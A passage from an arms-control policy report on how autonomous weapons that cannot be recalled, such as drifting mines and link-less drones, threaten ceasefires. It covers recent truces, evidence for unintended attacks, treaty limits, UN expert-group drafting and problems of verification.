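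Weapon autonomy had no proven role here either. The episode is better evidence for the value of recall, because the Israeli aircraft had crews who could obey a new order. If Israel had sent drones with no communication link, they would still have attacked even if Netanyahu had agreed to everything Trump asked. The recall also depended on pressure from Trump, who was willing to treat the Iranian launch as a possible mistake and had enough influence over Israel for his opinion to count.

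### Thailand and Cambodia, November 2025

Thailand and Cambodia fought for five days in July 2025 and signed an accord in October. On 10 November a landmine wounded Thai soldiers on patrol near the border, and one lost a foot. Thailand said that Cambodia had laid the mine recently, suspended the accord and postponed the release of 18 Cambodian prisoners. Cambodia denied laying new mines and said that earlier wars had left many in the area.

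The two countries disagreed about when the mine was laid. Neither side would have violated the ceasefire if it was old, but a new mine would have meant that Cambodia was preparing for more fighting while it talked peace. Investigators can sometimes tell old mines from new ones by rust, roots and disturbed soil, but their findings can settle the dispute only if both sides trust the investigators.

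Heavy fighting resumed in December, after other shootings and with the border dispute still unsettled, so the mine was not solely to blame. But the blast led directly to the suspension, which makes this the clearest recent case of a peace agreement being damaged by a weapon that could not be recalled. The mine had only the simplest kind of autonomy, and nobody has shown that AI was involved.

A second ceasefire began on 27 December and survived an incident in early January. Mortar fire wounded a Thai soldier, and the Thai army said that Cambodian officers had contacted a Thai unit and blamed an error by their own troops. Cambodia could explain the incident within hours because it knew which of its units had fired, whereas neither side could readily say who had laid the mine in the earlier incident, or when.

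### Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz

In April 2026 American officials claimed that Iran had lost track of some of its own mines. *Iran ‘unable to locate’ some mines in Strait of Hormuz*, an Indian Express article relaying a Guardian report, says that Iran laid the mines without coordination and may not have recorded every position, and that some may have drifted. Washington wanted the strait reopened as part of a truce. Iran promised to reopen it with "due consideration of technical limitations", which the officials took as a reference to the mines.

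The officials had an interest in making Iran look incompetent, and Iran had an interest in keeping the strait closed while it bargained. But if the officials' account is correct, Iran, unlike the United States at Haiphong, couldn't have handed over a complete chart even if it had wanted to.

American forces found more than 200 objects that looked like mines, but only 11 of them were, according to Sputnik's *Only 11 Out of 200 Mine-Like Objects Found in Hormuz* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but it was relaying an Axios report that cited American officials. If the figures are right, roughly 95% of the objects were harmless, but crews had to check them all. The clearance mission lasted four months, according to i24NEWS's *US conducted secret four-month mission to clear Iranian mines* (2026).

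Trump claimed that American forces had removed or destroyed every mine in the international waters of the Strait of Hormuz. Sputnik's *'If the US Cleared Hormuz, Why Don't Ships Pass Through?'* (2026) reports that Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, dismissed the idea that the strait was clear and asked why ships weren't passing through it. Shipowners can decide that the risk isn't worth taking without believing either government.

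Mines are autonomous in the basic sense, so autonomy did complicate the talks and the reopening of the strait. But these reports are not evidence that a mine sank a ship and the victim's government took the sinking for a betrayal.

### Truces in the war in Ukraine

In March 2025, President Putin agreed in a call with Trump to stop attacks on energy infrastructure for 30 days. Russia's defence ministry said that seven Russian drones were already flying towards energy sites in southern Ukraine when the order to stop came, and that Russian forces shot them all down, six with ground-based air defences and one with an aircraft.

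If the ministry's claim is true, a government can sometimes stop a weapon that it cannot recall. It has to know where the weapon is and have air defences within range, which is more realistic for a drone on a programmed route than for one searching for targets. But the claim rests on the ministry's word, and President Zelensky said that Russian attacks on civilian infrastructure continued that night.

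During a later truce, which lasted 30 hours over Easter in April 2025, each side accused the other of more than a thousand violations. On 6 May 2026 Ukraine began a unilateral ceasefire, and its foreign minister said that Russia had since attacked with 108 drones and three missiles. Zelensky counted 1,820 violations, according to *Ukraine says Russian strikes continued throughout night despite unilateral ceasefire* (Teslova, 2026). Russia had not agreed to this ceasefire, so the attacks showed that it rejected the offer, not that it had broken a promise.

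Both sides agreed to a truce from 9 to 11 May. Vanguard's *Russia, Ukraine trade accusations of ceasefire violations* (2026) reports no major strikes on the first day and only 44 Russian drones since 6 p.m. the day before, one of the lowest totals in months. Because the count began before the truce, it may include drones that Russia launched while attacks were still allowed. Telling those drones from ones launched during the truce would require the launch times.

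*Ukraine and Russia fight on despite US-mediated ceasefire* (Pruchnicka and Papachristou, 2026) reports that both countries described continued combat along the front. By the second day Ukraine had counted nearly 150 clashes, while Russia said it had shot down 57 Ukrainian drones and "responded in kind". Reuters could not verify the figures, according to Fakti's *Russian Defense Ministry* (2026). If both armies answer every attack in kind, one stray drone can start a local exchange that neither government wanted. But strays are unlikely to be the main explanation for nearly 150 clashes.

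In the autumn, Russia and Ukraine disagreed about whether there was a truce. Trump said in September that they had accepted an energy ceasefire, but strikes continued within hours (Meduza, *Trump claimed that Russia and Ukraine had agreed to an energy truce*, 2026). He announced another on 11 October (Euronews, *'Energy ceasefire' agreed between Russia and Ukraine, Trump says*, 2026). The next day Zelensky accused Russia of breaking it, while the Kremlin said talks were still going on (The Moscow Times, *Zelensky Accuses Russia of Breaking Energy Ceasefire as Kremlin Says Talks Ongoing*, 2026).

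On 13 October Zelensky said that Ukraine had not struck Russia's energy sector for two days but that Russia had not reciprocated (Doluda, *Kyiv stopped attacking Russia's oil refineries, Moscow continues pounding Ukraine's energy grid*, 2026). A Euronews headline that day also reported that a drone had killed a woman in Kyiv (*Trump insists Russia-Ukraine energy ceasefire is in place*, 2026). A month later Zelensky said that Russia had rejected a proposal to halt energy strikes (Report, *Zelenskyy*, 2026). On 19 November Ukraine's European allies called for a winter energy truce, which was still only a proposal (UNN, *Russia was offered an energy truce for the entire winter*, 2026).

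The Bayesian example assumes that North and South both know what they agreed to. In October 2026 the Kremlin had not confirmed that it had promised anything, so Ukraine could hardly ask whether an attack was an accident or a betrayal. Charap and colleagues recommend formal, specific agreements partly because vague wording in the Minsk agreements of 2014 and 2015 let Russia and Ukraine interpret them differently.

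Drones that can find their own targets are in use in this war, so a stray attack during one of these truces is quite possible. There is no public proof that one happened. Deliberate fighting and the lack of a clear agreement are enough to explain the violations.

### Proving that an attack was unintended

The obvious step after a stray attack is to call the other side and say it was an accident. India and Pakistan had a hotline for this, and proposals for Ukraine include something similar. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Drawing a line* (2025) recommends a joint commission in which the two militaries exchange information and hold each other accountable. The Loop's *How to monitor a new ceasefire in Ukraine* argues that such a direct line could keep minor incidents from escalating. A direct line gives each side time to investigate, but the explanation proves little, because a side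 that attacked deliberately would also call it an accident.

A warning before the attack is better evidence. Suppose an honest South warns North about its stray weapons 90% of the time, while a cheating South does so only 20% of the time, because a warning would let North's troops take cover. With a 50% chance of accidents, one attack raised North's suspicion that South was cheating to 15%. A warning would have brought that down to about 4%, and the lack of one would have raised it to about 59%. The warning also saves lives, even if North doesn't believe the explanation that comes with it.

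To give a useful warning, South would have to declare what kinds of weapons are still active, how many there are, where it sent them and when the last one will expire. The proposed Autonomous Incidents Agreement could provide for such declarations. But armies won't like publishing this information during a war, and a dishonest side could exaggerate it. If South claims that its drones last for nine hours when they last for six, it gains three hours in which it could blame new attacks on drones launched before the ceasefire. North could check the claim against drones it has captured.

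South could keep most of the list secret by giving a mediator a sealed copy before the ceasefire, to be opened only after an attack. It could also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the list that would no longer match if anyone changed the list. Either method would stop South from inventing a missing drone after an attack, but neither would show that the list was true when South wrote it.

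Launch records could then connect a particular attack to the list. In the example at the start of this report, the crew's log would show a launch at 11:20, a lost link at 11:35 and failed attempts to recall the drone after the governments signed at 11:50. The drone's log would be more convincing, but it would have to survive the explosion. Designers could put it in a small armoured recorder, like those on airliners, though this would add weight. Since the owner could forge either log, the recorder would need to sign and time-stamp each entry with a key that the crew can't reach.

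An authentic log can show that South launched the drone before the deadline and then lost contact, but not that South wanted to keep contact. A side that wanted to cheat could launch fifty drones at 11:55 with their receivers switched off and still produce authentic logs. The agreement would therefore also have to set a launch cutoff early enough for such weapons to expire by noon. Any launch after that cutoff would be a violation, whatever the intent.

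The two sides could also stop jamming shortly before the deadline. Drones with working receivers might then get the recall order, and a side that kept jamming would share the blame for any that didn't. But a side that turned its jammers off would expose itself to a last-minute attack, so both sides would probably have to stop together and under observation.

Independent monitors could check some of this. The international mission that monitored the Minsk ceasefire had no mandate to say who was responsible for a violation, which Charap and colleagues count among the agreement's flaws. The Loop argues that such ambiguity encourages cheating. Charap and colleagues calculate that the 3,300-km line in Ukraine would need about 330,000 peacekeepers at the ratio of past missions, so a new mission could not rely on people alone. They recommend using cameras, acoustic sensors, drones and radars on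 tethered balloons, with a centre to combine the data, and treating interference with the sensors as a violation.

Such sensors could help most with establishing the launch time. If radar shows a drone taking off from South's territory at 12:30, South can't claim that it was left over from the war. If radar shows that the drone had been circling since 11:20, South's explanation is much more believable. But small, low-flying drones are hard to track, and radar can't detect a weapon that has been lying on the seabed for weeks.

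## Whether states will accept limits on weapons that cannot be stopped

States first agreed in 1907 to limit weapons that outlast their users' control, after drifting mines from the Russo-Japanese War had continued to sink ships in Chinese waters. Article 1 of Hague Convention VIII, on submarine contact mines, bans unanchored mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them ceases to control them. The stray drone in the opening example would have met this requirement, because its battery died 45 minutes after the crew lost contact, but it could still have broken the ceasefire.

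The same article requires anchored mines to become harmless if they break loose, and torpedoes if they miss. Under Article 5, each country must do its utmost to remove its mines after the war and must tell its former enemy the location of any mines it laid off that enemy's coast.

Countries have kept some of these rules much better than others. Navies have generally obeyed the one on torpedoes. They give up little by doing so, since a live torpedo adrift also threatens the side that fired it. They have also largely honoured the duty to remove mines after a war, when the mines no longer bring any military advantage. The Allies organised years of sweeping after both world wars, and the United States swept Haiphong in 1973.

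The rule on loose mines has fared worse. The Convention applied only if every belligerent had joined. Russia had not, so the Convention did not formally bind anyone in the First World War. Live mines that had broken free killed sailors from neutral countries. In September 2022 a drifting mine damaged a Romanian minesweeper in the Black Sea, so the mine had evidently stayed live while adrift.

### Numbers for land mines

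In 1996 governments wrote a much more exact rule for land mines in Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. No more than 10% of anti-personnel mines scattered by artillery or aircraft may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup, such as a battery that runs down, so that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. If the two mechanisms fail independently, the backup may fail in at most 1% of mines. Under these limits, a field of 11,000 mines could have 1,100 still live after 30 days and 11 after 120 days.

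Anti-personnel mines laid by hand need the same devices unless the army fences, marks and guards the field. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the Protocol requires self-destruction or neutralization only "to the extent feasible". It does not cover anti-ship mines at sea, so the seabed weapons in the earlier examples would fall outside it. Countries could also delay meeting the standard for older stocks for up to nine years, and China, Pakistan and Russia did.

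The one-in-a-thousand standard is demanding. The United States scattered about 118,000 mines with self-destruct timers in the 1991 Gulf War, before the Protocol existed. Government auditors later reported that a contractor clearing one sector of Kuwait had found well over a thousand that had failed to destroy themselves. At the Protocol's rate, about 118 would have failed in the whole war.

Violations have been a bigger problem than faulty timers. Russia has been a party to Amended Protocol II of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2005, but since 2022 its forces have laid large numbers of mines in Ukraine with no timers and no fences around them.

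A stricter treaty does not necessarily keep its members longer. More than 160 countries joined the 1997 Ottawa treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines altogether, but in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared Russia. They remain bound by Amended Protocol II, which allows armies to use mines under restrictions such as timers.

### China's five conditions

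China has come closest to proposing a ban on weapons that nobody can stop. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, it divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones and listed five characteristics of the unacceptable kind. One is the impossibility of termination, meaning nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. A weapon seems to need all five characteristics to be classed as unacceptable, which would exclude the weapons most likely to cause trouble.

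| China's condition | Drifting contact mine | AI version of Russia's Molniya drone |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal | Yes | Yes |
| No human control during the whole task | Yes | Yes, once launched |
| Impossible to terminate | Yes | Yes, until it crashes or runs out of power |
| Kills regardless of conditions or targets | Arguably | No, if it looks for particular kinds of target |
| Learns by itself and outgrows human expectations | No | No known evidence |

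The last condition narrows the ban more than the others do. Few armed forces would want a weapon that taught itself new abilities during a battle, and one that also killed indiscriminately would already be illegal, so a ban on this combination would require China to give up almost nothing.

Under China's definition, acceptable weapons are ones that people can suspend at any time. A Molniya with no control antenna meets neither this definition nor China's definition of unacceptable weapons. If China dropped the last two conditions from its definition of unacceptable weapons, it would cover many weapons that operate without communications, probably including some that China's own forces want.

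### Pledges to deactivate

The United States took a different approach in its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (2023). More than fifty countries have endorsed the declaration, which is not legally binding. It calls for safeguards against failures, including the ability to respond "by disengaging or deactivating deployed systems, when such systems demonstrate unintended behavior".

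The condition at the end of that sentence matters for a ceasefire. If a ceasefire begins at noon and a drone that has lost its link hits a truck at 12:10, the drone is working as its designers intended, even though the political situation has changed. A government could therefore comply fully with the Declaration and still be unable to stop its weapons at noon. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, as revised in 2023, comes closer to addressing the problem. It requires autonomous weapons to finish their attacks within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions, or else break off or ask the operator.

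Since 2021, the ICRC has proposed binding limits on how long autonomous weapons operate, over what area and on what scale, along with human supervision and the ability to deactivate them in time. It wants these limits mainly to protect civilians. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC also asks states to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. It warns, for example, that a civilian bus used to carry soldiers could return to ordinary service before the weapon strikes.

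This restriction on targets would help passengers on the bus but would do little for a ceasefire. A tank would still be a permitted target at 12:10, after the truce had begun, so a drone could obey the rule and still break the truce by attacking it. Short enough limits on how long the weapons can operate would protect both civilians and ceasefires.

### What the UN experts drafted

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems spent 2024 to 2026 drafting "elements of an instrument" that may or may not become a treaty. Its December 2025 working draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), has several provisions on stopping weapons. Under the draft, states should control a weapon's effects, including by limiting its duration, its area and the number of attacks it can make by itself. They should prevent it from significantly changing its own mission parameters without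 human intervention. They should also ensure that people can deactivate it in good time "and/or" that it has a self-destruct, self-deactivation or self-neutralization mechanism.

A weapon that cannot be recalled could satisfy that last provision with a timer alone, and the draft sets no maximum for the timer. Amended Protocol II sets limits of 30 and 120 days for land mines, but the December wording would allow a seabed weapon to have a five-year timer. The provision also uses "should", which leaves states more discretion than "shall".

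The UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists a further version of the December draft in June, a draft report in July and a revision on 3 September, so the December wording on deactivation may have changed. Changes in September suggest that states were loosening the text. According to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026), the Chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, removed a paragraph on manufacturing and transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law. He said "shall" was unacceptable to some delegations, while "should" might weaken existing obligations. He described part of the paragraph on control measures as essentially in line with the group's 2023 report, which had already called for limits on duration, area and scale.

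The 3 September revision also added the words "as feasible" to the paragraph on human judgement. According to a United Nations transcript of that afternoon's debate, Sri Lanka objected that this would turn a legal duty into an operational preference. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots feared that states could now choose which control measures to apply. The rules on mines give some support to these concerns, since the rule with the same kind of qualification is the weaker one. Ukraine, whose forces fly the Hornet, backed the text and said it would ask only for minor edits, so it apparently did not expect the limits to ground its drones.

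The group's definition also matters for weapons that have lost their link. In den Bosch said on 4 September that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended, according to another United Nations transcript. A drone that a pilot usually steers would therefore count if it can also choose its own targets. But the group distinguished between attacking a specific formation that people had already identified and attacking a class of targets, such as any tank. A drone sent after a particular column may thus fall outside the definition even if nobody can call it back.

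The group adopted its report by consensus that evening. A week later, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute, according to an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

### Two more years

The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended early on 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press, relaying Reuters, reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. The CCW has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single refusal was enough to stop the proposal.

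The parties instead told the expert group to develop an instrument during 2027 and 2028. The group is to recommend the instrument's legal form in 2028, which could be a binding protocol, according to Anews. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", its president said in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The ICRC said the conference had missed an opportunity.

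Russia had set out its reasons in September, saying that the law of war already applies fully to these weapons and that it saw no convincing argument for preventive bans. It also claimed that autonomous weapons could considerably reduce the harm done in war, and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control. Reuters (2026) reports that the United States also argues that existing law is enough. Türkiye, which joined the consensus on the experts' report, said their work should not become a step towards a binding treaty. It did not want references to human control to create new legal standards or to require constant human control in every phase of a weapon's use.

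Supporters of new rules think time is running out. In den Bosch told Reuters that technology would overtake the talks if states waited. He also described the view that new rules are needed to settle who is accountable, since the law of war can place duties on states and individuals but not on machines. Austria argued that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way, and that another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not resolve the remaining disputes. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), issued with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, called for a one-year mandate because armed forces were already deploying autonomous weapons.

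The law of war applies to autonomous weapons, as Russia and the United States say, but it mainly governs whom and what an army may attack, and how. A lawful strike on a tank could still wreck a ceasefire. Supporters of a treaty concentrate on civilians and accountability, so a treaty that met all their demands might still allow a weapon to go on attacking military targets for weeks after a truce.

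Supporters could take the question to the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in one of the Assembly's committees that called for negotiations on an instrument on autonomous weapons, Anews reports. A treaty made there could set a standard, as the Ottawa treaty did, but it would bind only the countries that joined. If Russia and the United States stayed out, it would not cover many of the weapons most likely to threaten a ceasefire.

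### Inspecting a timer

Even a binding limit would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missile silos from satellite photographs, but a drone that disarms itself after an hour may look identical to one that doesn't, because the difference could be one line of code.

If an owner let inspectors read that software, they would still have to confirm that each weapon had the same software installed. The owner could also install different software after they left, which might take a few days for a large fleet. Governments guard this information closely. Türkiye said it would not read the experts' report as requiring anyone to share source code or training data.

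Inspectors could instead test the weapons by arming a random sample of mines and waiting for them to expire. If 29 out of 29 expire on time, inspectors can be 95% confident that no more than 10% of the stock would fail. To establish the one-in-a-thousand standard with the same confidence, they would have to test about 3,000 mines over four months without a single failure. An owner with a small stockpile would have to use up much of it. A dishonest owner could also program the weapons to recognise a test, for example by checking whether they were at a known proving ground.

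Physical limits are easier to check than software. An inspector can weigh a drone's battery, measure how much power the motor draws and work out that the drone cannot fly for more than an hour, whatever its code contains. The owner could fit a bigger battery later, but it would add weight and might be visible. Inspectors can only partly check a receiver this way, because seeing an antenna doesn't tell them whether the drone will follow the commands it receives.

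This method works best on small aerial drones, which need it least because they soon run out of power anyway. A seabed weapon can lie dormant on very little power, and a nuclear-powered torpedo like Poseidon has no practical battery limit. An enemy would have to trust the software in these weapons or insist that they stay in port.

### Limits that states might keep anyway

Some limits need no inspection because a state gains from them whatever its enemy does. Let c be a state's loss from missed attacks when it adopts a limit, b its benefit from its own limit, and e its added benefit if the enemy accepts the same limit. A state gains b − c if it adopts the limit alone, and each side gains b + e − c if both adopt it. The values below are invented.

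| Limit | c | b | e | Worth if adopted alone | Worth to each if both adopt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timers on scattered mines | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Two-hour authorizations during talks | 10 | 4 | 9 | −6 | 3 |
| Self-destruction whenever the link fails | 20 | 3 | 9 | −17 | −8 |

Armies have their own good reason to put timers on scattered mines, since they may want to advance over the same ground. American scatterable mines could expire after as little as four hours. Boundaries that keep drones out of neutral countries also serve a state's own interests, because a stray attack there could bring in a new enemy. Authenticated recall signals on expensive weapons often do too, and the safety rules in the CNAS and Hoover exercise probably do as well.

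A treaty could do the most good in the second row, but cheating is also most tempting there. Both sides gain 3 by using short authorizations, but if one keeps the bargain, the other can cheat and gain 9. Without some way to detect cheating, neither side has much reason to adopt short authorizations. In the last row, a treaty would fail even with perfect inspection, because jamming would destroy too many useful weapons.

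A country's place in this table can change during a war. Once a ceasefire is two days away, a missed attack may matter less, and the loss from adopting the second limit might fall from 10 to 3. Each side would then gain by adopting it even if the other did not. But if an army is using the last hours before a ceasefire to do as much damage as it can, as the United States did before its truce with Iran, the loss will rise. This is a reason to put such limits in the ceasefire agreement, with a start date, as well as in a general treaty.

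Enemies can also agree on rules for conduct that each side can see. The Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972, had no inspectors and no limits on the number of ships. It barred ships from aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side in mock attacks and required notice of dangerous exercises. Officers from both navies met every year to review what had gone wrong. By a common estimate, serious incidents fell from more than a hundred a year in the late 1960s to about forty, though relations between the two governments were improving at the same time.

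Horowitz's proposed Autonomous Incidents Agreement would borrow this approach. Two states could tell each other how their drones behave near foreign ships and what signal a drone gives after losing contact with its operator, and each could then watch whether the other's drones behaved as described. At a yearly meeting, they could raise strange encounters before one became a crisis. They could also exchange figures for how long each type of weapon stays active, though the other side could not confirm those by watching from a ship. The agreement would be most useful if states signed it in peacetime, because a government that first announces during a war that its weapons expire after six hours will struggle to convince the people under attack.
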